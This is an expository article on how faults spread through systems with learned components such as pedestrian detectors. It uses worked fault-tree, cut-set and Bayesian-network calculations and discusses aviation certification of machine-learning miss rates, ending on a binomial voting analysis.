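# How Failures Propagate Through Systems Containing an Autonomous Component

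## Faults, errors, failures and the systems they move through

Failure propagation is the process by which a defect or a wrong value in one part of a system spreads to other parts and, in the worst case, causes harm. Engineers have long studied it in aircraft, railways, power stations and computers, mostly assuming that somebody could write down what every part was supposed to do. Many systems now contain an autonomous component, which fits this assumption badly. Such a component perceives, decides or acts without step-by-step human command, and it usually contains a model learned from data. Self-driving cars, drones, warehouse robots and software agents that run on language models all have one. The rest of the system is mostly conventional hardware, software and people. A wrong output from the learned part has to pass through the rest of the system before it hurts anyone, and faults in the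 conventional parts can also spread through the learned part.

### The chain from fault to failure

The usual vocabulary comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that everyday speech mixes up. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers stops being correct. An *error* is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, such as a wrong number in memory, that may later lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so identifying it takes some judgement. Faults can lie dormant for years. For example, a programming mistake in an unused branch of code causes no error until some input activates it by making that branch run.

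Inside a component, computation turns one error into further errors. If one of them reaches the component's interface, the component delivers wrong service to whatever depends on it, and has therefore failed. That failure is an external fault for the dependent component, where it produces an error, and the sequence starts again. A component's failure is also a fault in the larger system that contains it. Whether an engineer should call an event a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the system's boundary lies, and much confusion in discussions of accidents comes from people drawing that boundary in different places.

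Many errors disappear before they affect a system's output, which is called masking. The system may have redundancy that absorbs the error (sometimes by accident, since it is hard to build anything with no redundancy at all), or the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it. Avižienis and colleagues point out that masking can conceal a gradual loss of the redundancy that absorbs errors, so a system may be running on its last spare while everything looks normal.

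### A car that must brake for a pedestrian

Take a hypothetical car that drives itself along a city street while a pedestrian is about to step into its lane. Six parts matter.

| Part | What it delivers | One way it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Many images per second | The lens fogs up and the images blur |
| Learned detector | A box and a label for each object it recognises | It outputs no box for the pedestrian |
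| Planner | A path and a speed | It requests braking too late |
| Brake controller | A pressure command to the brakes | It commands less pressure than the planner requested |
| Main brakes | Friction at the wheels | A valve sticks |
| Backup brakes | Friction through a separate circuit when the main brakes do not respond | A slow leak has emptied the circuit |

Both sets of brakes take their command from the same controller. Real vehicles are more complex. The typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate computer-vision components, whose outputs go through fusion and localisation modules before planning starts. The order is still perception, planning, then control.

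Suppose the lens fogs up. The blurred image is an external fault for the detector. It makes the detector's internal values wrong, and the detector fails when it sends out a list of objects that omits the pedestrian. The planner correctly computes a constant-speed path from that list. Both sets of brakes work, but no part of the system has requested braking, so the brake controller correctly does nothing. The car is now in a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the surroundings. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, nobody is hurt and the failure may never be noticed. If the box is missing from one image but present in the next, the planner may still request braking in time, in which case the system has masked the error.

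The form of a failure affects how far it travels. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish content failures (wrong information) from timing failures (too early or too late) and from halts, where the output stops changing or stops arriving. They also separate signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A simple timer can detect that a camera has stopped sending images. A missing box is harder to catch because it is an unsignalled content failure.

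### Where wrong outputs come from

A wrong output can start with a random hardware failure, such as the sticking valve. Nobody can predict when a particular part will wear out or break, though its maker may know the average rate. A wrong output can also start with a design mistake, such as a programmer's confusion of units in the brake controller, which produces the same wrong command every time the same conditions recur. Car engineers call these mistakes systematic faults. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers both kinds.

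Neither description fits a detector that misses a person in a dark coat at dusk while every chip works and the software runs as written. This is a functional insufficiency, in which an intact component working as built gives a wrong output because its function is not good enough for the situation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) devotes a standard to the concept, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its examples include the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and it singles out machine learning as a technology to which they are relevant. The specific condition of a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour, here dusk, is a *triggering condition*. ISO's formal definition emphasizes the shortcoming behind the output, which may be in the specification of the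 whole vehicle's behaviour or in the specification or performance of a single element.

The vehicle-level kind is easy to overlook. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which a pedestrian stands hidden between two parked cars and an approaching vehicle follows its lane at a speed that leaves no time to stop. They trace the hazard to a gap in the specification, which did not state that the street contains occluded areas and that people can be in them. A vehicle with entirely hand-written software would have the same gap. If the vehicle uses learned models, the gap also extends to the training data, which then need labelled examples of occluded areas.

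ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, but justifies a separate standard on the grounds that the countermeasures differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the split because developers must keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and adds that the measures in ISO 26262 give no clear way to validate a safety concept when the sensors are noisy. To avoid part of this problem, Nolte and colleagues suggest analysing hazards at the level of the vehicle's behaviour, without specifying the cause, and working out the causes afterwards.

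The type of fault makes little difference when tracing a failure downstream, because the planner receives the same incomplete list of objects whether a camera chip failed or the detector missed a person in a dark coat. It does matter for prevention, since replacing the camera fixes a failed chip but not a detector whose training data contained too few people at dusk.

### What a learned component changes

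A learned component has no complete specification. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, defines an AI model as something that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge" (as quoted by Nolte and colleagues). An engineer can check the brake controller against a written requirement, but no formal statement defines which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian, so the detector's training examples have to serve as its specification. The National Academies report concludes that a specification made of examples will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Because the specification is incomplete, the planner's designers have no list of the wrong detector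 outputs they must prepare for.

It can also be wrong without any sign of failure, producing the same valid output for an empty street as for a street where it has missed a pedestrian. The National Academies report recommends giving each learned component a second mechanism that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training, but also explains why such novelty detection is never perfect. Networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that the training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it the same way, and the mechanism will raise no alarm.

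The error rate depends on the situation, which is the biggest difficulty for anyone using it in calculations. Darkness, rain, fog and snow make the visual signal ambiguous. Learning methods also tend to reduce the overall error rate in ways that worsen performance on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common. The National Academies report gives the example of a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then deploy where the patients are very different.

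Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 at dusk. On a test set with 2% dusk encounters, the average miss rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.2%. In a winter month with 30% dusk encounters, the same detector misses about 1.6%, eight times as many. Its error rate therefore depends on the mix of situations as well as on the detector itself. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies this idea in a statistical test for detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The developer selects a threshold on recorded data from one condition and applies it unchanged to data from another. The performance target carries over only if the new data show, at a stated error probability, that the limit still holds.

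Developers try to contain the problem by restricting where the system may run. The operational design domain is the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which a system is meant to work. The National Academies report describes a system for freeways only, in daytime and good weather. A suitable domain for the braking car is the one Nolte and colleagues assume in their case: straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction, parking lanes alongside, pedestrians, and stationary vehicles of various types. Such a boundary helps less than it seems to, because the car must detect when it has left the domain, and if it measures fog or light with another learned component, that component makes errors too. Dusk and occluded pedestrians can also fall well inside the boundary.

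### Reliable and safe are different properties

Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safer if it has a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs, since the pressure never reaches the level at which a rupture does great damage. Whether the thick tank is worse overall depends on how much rarer and how much more violent its explosions are, which the example leaves open.

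Both cases also occur in vehicles. The vehicle that passes the row of parked cars at full speed is reliable in every part and unsafe. A slow shuttle on a closed campus that stops several times an hour because it detects pedestrians who are not there is unreliable and irritating, but probably quite safe. If the same detector were in a car on a fast road with a lorry close behind, the needless stops would be hazards. The detector therefore can't be called safe or unsafe on its own, and a better accuracy score for it is, strictly, evidence about reliability.

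### From the parts to the whole

Even if safety belongs to the whole system, testing the whole system without examining its parts cannot show that it is safe enough when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. After n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. (With a flat prior on a constant failure rate, the chance of surviving m more hours is n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n.) Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that by tests alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

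Aircraft get certified anyway because the evidence includes more than tests. Engineers who understand each critical part in nearly complete detail have good reason to believe that no serious fault remains. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, given this prior confidence, n hours without failure can support a prediction of roughly another 10n. They consider such understanding infeasible for learned components and doubt that systems containing them can support the same prediction.

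Developers therefore have to rely heavily on evidence about the parts, and the standards rely on it without explaining how. For vehicles at Level 3 and above, which drive themselves while the system is engaged, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a numerical risk limit for the vehicle into performance that developers can verify in each component. The standard "stays vague on how to accomplish that", according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. Nolte and colleagues find a similar gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes the system-level analysis is complete before work on the AI component begins.

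Engineers have tools for inferring how a system will behave from what they know about its parts. These include fault trees, which combine component failures through logical gates, and contracts, which state what a component guarantees under which assumptions. Suppose a self-driving car's detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in its test set, its planner has passed every check against its written requirements, and its brake supplier has decades of failure statistics. The car's braking also changes what its camera records next. Under what conditions do these facts support a claim about how often the car will hit someone?

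## How a fault tree is built and calculated

Engineers use fault trees to combine facts like these. A fault tree begins with one unwanted event in the whole system, the *top event*, and works backwards to the smaller events that could cause it. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the method in 1962, on the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and Boeing then improved it (Rausand, 2005). According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. By then nuclear engineers already had the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

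### From the top event down

The analyst first chooses the top event and states the conditions under which it counts. For the braking car, the top event could be "the car does not brake for a pedestrian who steps into its lane", with a probability per encounter. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is a different top event and needs its own tree. An aircraft designer with 30 unwanted events and 5 candidate designs needs 150 trees. NASA cautions in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a tree covers only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst considers realistic.

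The analyst then asks what could directly cause the top event, what could directly cause each of those causes, and so on, connecting the levels with logical gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs, that of an AND gate if all inputs occur, and that of a voting gate if at least k of its n inputs occur. For example, a car that takes the middle reading of three wheel-speed sensors can get a badly wrong speed only if at least two sensors are wrong. The analyst stops at *basic events*, assigning each a probability without tracing its causes further.

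If a gate's inputs are independent, its output probability can be calculated from their probabilities alone. For an AND gate, it is the product of the input probabilities. For an OR gate, it is one minus the probability that no input occurs, which is close to the sum of the input probabilities when all are small. For a two-out-of-three voting gate whose inputs each have probability p, it is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.0003 when p is 0.01.

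In the car, braking fails if the brakes receive no command, or if they receive one and both circuits fail. This tree leaves out the planner to keep the calculation short, and all its probabilities are invented.

| Basic event | Symbol | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Camera delivers no usable image | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Detector misses the pedestrian in usable images | D | 10⁻³ |
| Controller sends no pressure command | K | 10⁻⁶ |
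| Main brakes fail | M | 10⁻⁴ |
| Backup brakes fail | B | 10⁻³ |

For hardware, these probabilities usually come from failure rates. A part with a constant failure rate λ fails within a time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is roughly λt when λt is small. The detector's probability doesn't come from a failure rate, and it is harder to determine where it could come from.

### Cut sets and their arithmetic

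A *minimal cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. The car has four: {C}, {D}, {K} and {M, B}. Even without numbers, these sets show that the car has three single points of failure and that adding a third brake circuit would not remove any of them.

Adding up the probabilities of the four sets gives the total:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁶ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻³

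The sum counts an encounter twice if two cut sets occur in it. An exact calculation subtracts these overlaps (the inclusion–exclusion principle), but here they come to about 10⁻⁸, which is too small to matter. The car fails to brake about once in a thousand encounters, and the detector accounts for 99% of these failures. Perfect brakes would reduce the failure rate by one part in ten thousand.

Finding the cut sets first matters when the same basic event appears in more than one place. Both brake circuits take their command from the same controller, so an analyst might reasonably draw the brake branch as "controller or main brakes fail" AND "controller or backup brakes fail". Multiplying the probabilities of the two halves gives (1.01 × 10⁻⁴) × (1.001 × 10⁻³), or about 10⁻⁷, but this treats one controller as two independent ones. A controller failure disables both circuits at once, so the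 correct cut sets are {K} and {M, B}. Their total probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, about eleven times the first result.

Now give the car a radar that misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and let the planner brake if either the camera channel or the radar reports somebody. Losing sight of the pedestrian now requires the radar to miss as well, so the cut sets become {C, R}, {D, R}, {K} and {M, B}:

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

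Although the radar misses ten times as often as the detector, adding it reduces the total about ninetyfold. This calculation holds only if the radar's misses are independent of the detector's, and a shared cause such as heavy rain would undo much of the gain. Braking on either report also causes more braking when no one is there, which this tree doesn't count. The controller hasn't changed, but its share of the total has grown from 0.1% to 9% because the total is smaller.

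### Assembling a tree from its components

Drawing trees by hand is slow, and the drawings go out of date as the design changes. Since the 1990s, engineers have developed methods that store the failure logic with each component and let software assemble the tree. *Model-based Dependability Analysis* (Sharvia, Kabir and colleagues) reviews the main ones. In all of them, someone states which deviations at each component's inputs lead to which deviations at its outputs. The usual types of deviation are omission (nothing is delivered), commission (something is delivered that shouldn't be), late delivery and a wrong value.

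Here is such a table for a hypothetical brake controller.

| What happens at the input or inside | What the brakes receive | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No braking request, though one is needed | No command (omission) | Passes the failure on |
| A request when the road is clear | An unneeded command (commission) | Passes it on |
| A late request | A late command | Passes it on |
| A plausible request that is too weak | Too little pressure (wrong value) | Passes it on |
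| An impossible value, which the controller rejects | No command (omission) | Turns one type into another |
| One corrupted message, which the controller replaces with a spare copy | The correct command | Stops the failure |
| A correct request, but the controller's processor halts | No command (omission) | Starts a failure |

Reading the table from right to left gives a formula: a command is omitted if there is an omitted request, OR an impossible value, OR a halted processor. The planner's table gives the causes of an omitted request, which might include a pedestrian missing from the list of objects. The software keeps replacing each input deviation with the upstream component's formula for it until only basic events remain. This produces a fault tree without anyone having to think about the whole system at once.

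The methods differ in how they store and combine the logic. Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation, from 1993, gives each module a set of logical equations, but engineers must do much of the analysis by hand. The later Failure Propagation and Transformation Calculus treats the design as a network through which failure tokens travel. It starts every component with normal input, passes any deviations to neighbouring components, and repeats until no new deviations appear. HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) reads annotations that designers add in ordinary modelling tools such as Simulink, then produces fault trees and a table of each component failure's effects on the system. It can also represent a processor failure that stops all the software running on that processor. In component fault trees, each component has a small tree with ports for its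 inputs and outputs. The error annex of AADL, a language for describing hardware and software architectures, attaches a state machine of error states to each component or connection.

Manolios, Siu and colleagues show in *A Model-Based Framework for Analyzing the Safety of System Architectures* how much wiring alone can change the probability of a top event. In their model, inspired by the Boeing 777, the top event is the loss of one pilot's primary flight display. There are two units of each of three input types, such as inertial reference units, but both units of each type send their data through the same input/output module. The three modules account for more than 99.99% of the top event's probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Reconnecting the inputs so that each module handles a mixture of types reduces this probability to 2.16 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost 14,000 times lower, without making any component more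 reliable. A figure that small depends heavily on the assumption that the basic events are independent, which Manolios and colleagues state but leave for others to validate. The comparison between the two designs is probably more trustworthy than either number.

The same framework can express a check that converts one kind of failure into another. Suppose a processing module compares readings from two sensors. If both readings are wrong and happen to agree, bad data get through undetected. If the comparison catches the errors, the module withholds its output, and the wrong value becomes a loss of service.

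A table of this kind is hard to write for a learned component. In the pedestrian detector's "blurred image" row, for example, the output could be a correct list, a list without the pedestrian, a list with the pedestrian labelled as a post, or a list with a pedestrian who isn't there. The outcome depends on the particular pixels, so knowing that the image is blurred isn't enough to predict it. Entering every output deviation in every row would be cautious, but the tree would then treat each slight blur as a missed pedestrian, which makes the result useless. Probabilistic versions of the calculus allow a row to have several outcomes with different probabilities, which suits a detector better, provided someone can supply the probabilities.

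The last row of the controller's table is a worse problem. In that row, a correct request leads to an omission because a processor halts, and processors have failure rates. A detector can also omit an output when its input is correct, but the cause is a functional insufficiency, for which the engineer has no failure rate to look up.

The formulas also assume that faults can only make things worse. Manolios and colleagues build this into their language by excluding negation, so that the absence of a fault can never cause another fault. This is sensible for valves and network switches, but a detector trained on images from a slightly blurry lens might do worse when a mechanic fits a sharper one, and a tree without negation cannot represent that. Engineers can instead inject faults into an executable model of the system and observe the effects, but as Sharvia and colleagues point out, the result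 is only as complete as the list of faults to inject.

### What a static tree leaves out

An ordinary fault tree is static: it records which combinations of events are enough to cause the top event and gives each event one fixed probability. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, argue that analysts compensate for this simplification with cautious assumptions, and so don't know how cautious their result is. The result can overestimate the risk, which wastes money, or underestimate it, which makes the system less safe.

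A static fault tree does not record the order of events. Suppose a switch brings in a car's backup brakes when the main ones fail. If the switch breaks first, the backup never engages, but if it breaks after the backup has taken over, the car still stops. An AND gate joining the main brake failure and the switch failure counts both sequences as system failures. When the main brakes and the switch have small, constant failure rates, the two orders are about equally likely, so the static answer is roughly double the true one. Dynamic fault trees, introduced in 1992, have additional gates for such cases, including a priority-AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a given order. Pandora, an extension of HiP-HOPS, produces minimal cut sequences instead of minimal cut sets.

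This precision takes a lot of computation. Solving a tree with ordered events generally means tracking the states the system can be in, and a system of 29 parts that can each be working or broken already has more than 500 million. Solving the tree is even harder if the system changes its mode of operation. *Compositional Dependability Analysis of Dynamic Systems with Uncertainty* (Kabir, 2016) uses the fuel system of a twin-engine aircraft as its running example. Fuel takes different routes in different modes, so a given valve matters in some modes and not in others. Kabir attaches the failure logic to a diagram of modes and solves the resulting trees with Petri nets (networks in which moving tokens represent changes of state) or Bayesian networks. The effect of a failure also depends on the mode in a car that alternates between automated and human driving, since a missed detection has quite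 different consequences when a person is steering.

A probability in a fault tree can depend on how often parts are inspected and repaired. The backup brakes' 10⁻³, for example, could come from a slow leak that starts at a rate of one per million hours and goes unnoticed until the next inspection, which happens every 2,000 hours. On average a leak lasts half an interval before someone finds it, so the brakes are out of action for about 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻³ of the time. If a fleet owner halves the number of inspections, this probability doubles, but nothing in the tree would show the change.

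Dependence between events can have a larger effect. Suppose the backup brakes fail one time in a thousand under normal load but one time in ten when they have to do all the work. Both circuits then fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the earlier figure, and the total for the car with radar nearly doubles, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Tolo and Andrews's method accounts for dependence while keeping most of the ordinary tree. The analyst identifies each group of dependent events and builds a small Petri net or Markov model for it, including repairs and changes of load. This model provides joint probabilities, such as the chance that the main brakes have failed while the backup works. Software then converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one basic event at a time. The paths that end in the top event are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities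 can be added without correction. Along each path, the calculation uses joint probabilities within a dependent group and multiplies everything else as usual. The latest version extends the method from single components to whole subsystems, but someone must still identify the dependence and quantify it.

Feedback loops are the remaining difficulty. In the space shuttle, the orbiter sent a control signal to the main engine, which returned a feedback signal, so a failure in either could cause the other to fail. Repeatedly replacing formulas with other formulas would never end in such a loop. The software of Manolios and colleagues detects the repetition, cuts it where the logic still gives a unique answer, and reports an error where it doesn't. This is enough to determine whether a failure can travel around a loop, but not whether an error grows or shrinks on each pass, which is what matters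 when a car's braking changes the next image its camera records.

### A Bayesian network for a whole vehicle

A Bayesian network represents events as nodes and gives each node a table of probabilities that depend on its parents. An analyst can convert any fault tree into one by making the basic events parent nodes and turning each gate into a table containing only zeros and ones. The analyst can then replace the zeros and ones with values in between, or add a shared parent such as rain. The network can also be used to work out the likely causes of an observed failure. For example, if the car with radar has failed to brake, the probability that the radar missed the pedestrian rises from 1% to about 90%.

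Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, apply the combination to an entire self-driving vehicle, with collision as the top event and 29 basic events. They set the total failure rate at 100 FIT (failures per billion hours), a limit taken from the ASIL B level of ISO 26262. That limit applies to random hardware failures, and they acknowledge extending it to software only "notionally". At this rate, the probability of a collision over 10,000 hours of operation is about 0.001. They report that perception contributes most, with 46.06 FIT, followed by external factors (18.93), decision-making (18.85) and motion control (16.16).

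The input rates do not come from vehicles, so this result is not evidence that perception causes nearly half the risk in self-driving cars. Dai and Kantarci assigned the rates randomly, on the condition that they add up to the limit, and repeated the process to obtain averages and confidence intervals. All 18 events that can cause a collision on their own ended up between 4.4 and 6.6 FIT. Eight of the 18 belong to perception, and eight eighteenths is 44%. Perception comes first because the tree divides it into more events. If the analysts had split braking into eight separate events, motion control would have looked much more dangerous.

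Camera, lidar, radar, GPS and inertial sensor all sit under a single AND gate, so the tree treats a car that has lost its camera, lidar and radar as still working as long as its GPS works. The paper criticises fault trees for assuming independence, but the network it builds by the standard conversion reproduces the tree's result exactly, because the conversion can't add dependencies that weren't already in the tree.

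Dai and Kantarci offer their rates as targets for designers, which is a more defensible use, but 6.46 FIT for failing to detect an object is a very strict target. If a car had to brake for one pedestrian per hour, its detector could miss only about one pedestrian in 155 million.

### Working backwards from an accident

Engineers use cut sets to identify what could go wrong in a system. After an accident, an investigator has to decide which of the several things that did go wrong caused it. The obvious test, whether the accident would still have happened without a given event, does not work in systems with redundancy. If the controller and both brake circuits all failed, repairing any one of them would not have prevented the accident, so by this test none of them caused it.

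Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, address the problem with a theory by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which lets the investigator also change other events when testing a suspected cause. Their example is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where the public watches an underwater camera and rings a virtual bell when fish are waiting at a lock. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the lock operator both fail to act. Suppose the power is out and the public has missed the fish, but the operator is alert. Intuitively, the power cut was to blame and the public's lapse was irrelevant. The fault tree gives the same result because its intermediate event "alert fails" never occurred, so no path connects the public's lapse to the lock's failure.

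But the same logic can also be drawn as "electricity or public fails" AND "electricity or operator fails". The cut sets and probabilities are the same, yet under Halpern and Pearl's original definition the public's lapse now counts as a cause, because every event on its path to the top occurred. The two drawings of the car's brake branch differ in the same way. If the controller is dead, the main valve is stuck and the backup circuit is healthy, the valve counts as a cause in only one of them.

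Caltais and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because an intermediate event represents something real that might fail for a reason the analyst never thought of. A tree that follows the system's real subsystems allows for that possibility. Investigators who don't want their verdict to depend on how the tree is drawn can use a later, modified definition, in which a cause is a smallest set of events that happened and whose absence would have prevented the top event. If the controller and both circuits fail, the two causes are the controller with the main brakes and the controller with the backup. Software can quickly check whether a set of basic events is a cause under this definition. Under the original definition, the same check is NP-complete, so its running time may grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Caltais and colleagues have not yet tested how their algorithms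 perform in practice.

Suppose the car with radar hits a pedestrian, and the records show that the detector and the radar both missed them while everything else worked. Both misses are causes under every definition, and the tree as drawn shows why. The investigator will then want to know whether the detector missed because of the dusk, the dark coat or a gap in the training data, but the tree doesn't show this because it has nothing below the detector's miss.

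## Giving a learned component a place in the fault tree

The detector's miss probability dominated the car's fault tree, but its value was invented. To use the method on a real vehicle, an analyst has to decide what that probability means for a component that never wears out, and then find its value. Civil aviation has the most explicit rules about failure probabilities, but they exclude software from the calculation by design.

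### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aircraft designers start from the effect a failure would have on the aircraft and the people in it. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure has to be, and the more rigorously engineers have to develop the parts that could cause it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces this scale from the industry guideline ARP4754A.

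| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Engineers show that hardware meets the probability, often with a fault tree, but software only has to meet the level, which sets how thoroughly they must develop and check it. Under the software guideline DO-178C, they link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidelines intentionally leave out failure probabilities for software and focus on finding and correcting development errors.

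This makes sense because software mistakes are systematic faults, which don't occur at an average rate the way failures of worn valves do. Guidance from Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA's *Gaining reasonable knowledge on aircraft design risk*, lists software among the systems that "do not fail probabilistically".

The level depends on what the aircraft uses the software for. Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, considers a classifier that recognises signs on runways and taxiways. The classifier needs level D if it only announces signs to a pilot who is fully in charge, level C if it can also trigger an emergency stop, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis by itself.

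Leaving software out of a fault tree amounts to giving its errors a probability of zero. That is defensible if the developers have good grounds to think they have removed the errors that matter, but developers of a learned component don't have those grounds. As Durand and colleagues point out, a model may have millions of parameters, and no engineer can trace a requirement to any one of them because training determined their values. Developers can follow every step of a careful process and still know, before the first flight, that their detector will miss some signs.

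### A frequency without randomness

A trained network that has stopped learning is as deterministic as any other program. What varies is the input. If each possible input arrives with some probability, then wrong answers also have a frequency, and Pai uses this to define the failure probability of a learned model:

P(failure) = sum of Pr(x) over all inputs x that the model gets wrong

Suppose a detector can receive only four different images, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and it gets the last two wrong. Its failure probability is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

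*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls the same quantity the probability of misclassification per random input. It calls the distribution of inputs in real use the *operational profile*, a term from conventional software testing, where engineers have long estimated reliability by sampling inputs in the proportions that users produce them. The definition therefore applies to hand-written components as well as learned ones. A program with a leap-year bug, for example, also fails with a calculable frequency. The practical difference is that engineers can fix the leap-year bug once they know about it, whereas retraining a detector can produce one that misses different images.

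Developers cannot calculate the sum for a real camera, because there are too many possible images and their probabilities are unknown, so they have to estimate it from a sample. Pai proves that for a binary classifier, if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the failure probability equals the generalisation error, which is the expected error on new inputs. The error rate on a test set therefore estimates the failure probability needed for the fault tree, provided the test images resemble those in operation.

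Durand and colleagues build a certification procedure on this idea. A learned function receives both an assurance level and a maximum failure probability from the fault tree. In their illustrative list of hazards, failure to detect the runway is a major failure with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The applicant lists the conditions in which the model will operate and their expected proportions, and a separate team keeps a test set that the developers never see. It includes rare cases, weighted by their likelihood in operation. Beyond that, certifiers would treat the model as a black box, much as they already do when they qualify hardware.

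Regulators have not settled the matter. Durand and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards an estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. Pai adds that the agency's 2024 guidance doesn't clarify how to derive a component's performance requirements from a safety objective. EASA (2026) still lists the third issue of that guidance as "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation directors.

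### From a safety budget to a miss rate

Pai fills this gap for one example, an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had already analysed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network looks for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. If the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. The system also has an automatic braking function, which Pai leaves out of the analysis.

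A missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway. The fault tree allots the learned component a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Since an aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, Dmitriev and colleagues halved this figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, and Pai keeps that value. It is in effect the permitted chance of missing one sign.

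Pai changes the tree itself in two ways. First, Pai classes a missing warning as a malfunction, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues treated it as a loss of the warning function. Pai's reason is that the equipment can be switched on, healthy and available and still miss a sign. Second, Pai includes a basic event for insufficient performance of the learned component, although the recommended practice allows basic events only for hardware failures. As usual, the tree excludes errors in the conventional software.

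The system doesn't rely on a single image. It collects the network's answers to 12 successive images and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them are hits, in any order. It therefore overlooks a sign if at least 7 of the 12 images are misses. This is a voting gate like the one for the wheel-speed sensors, with images in place of sensors. If the network misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the probability of overlooking the sign is a binomial tail:

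P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

There are 792 ways to choose exactly 7 of the 12 images, so the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The component would therefore miss about one sign in 20,000, even though its network misses one image in ten.

Pai also solves the equation in reverse to find the worst acceptable network performance. The next table gives the result for several miss rates. The limit of 0.124 and the requirement of 0.1 come from Pai's paper, and the other values follow from the same formula.

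| Misses per image | Probability of overlooking a sign | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 25% |
| 0.112 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 52% |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| 0.150 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 336% |

Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson distribution and got a looser requirement of at most 0.19 misses per image, with 5 hits to confirm. In the binomial formula, those values give about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget.

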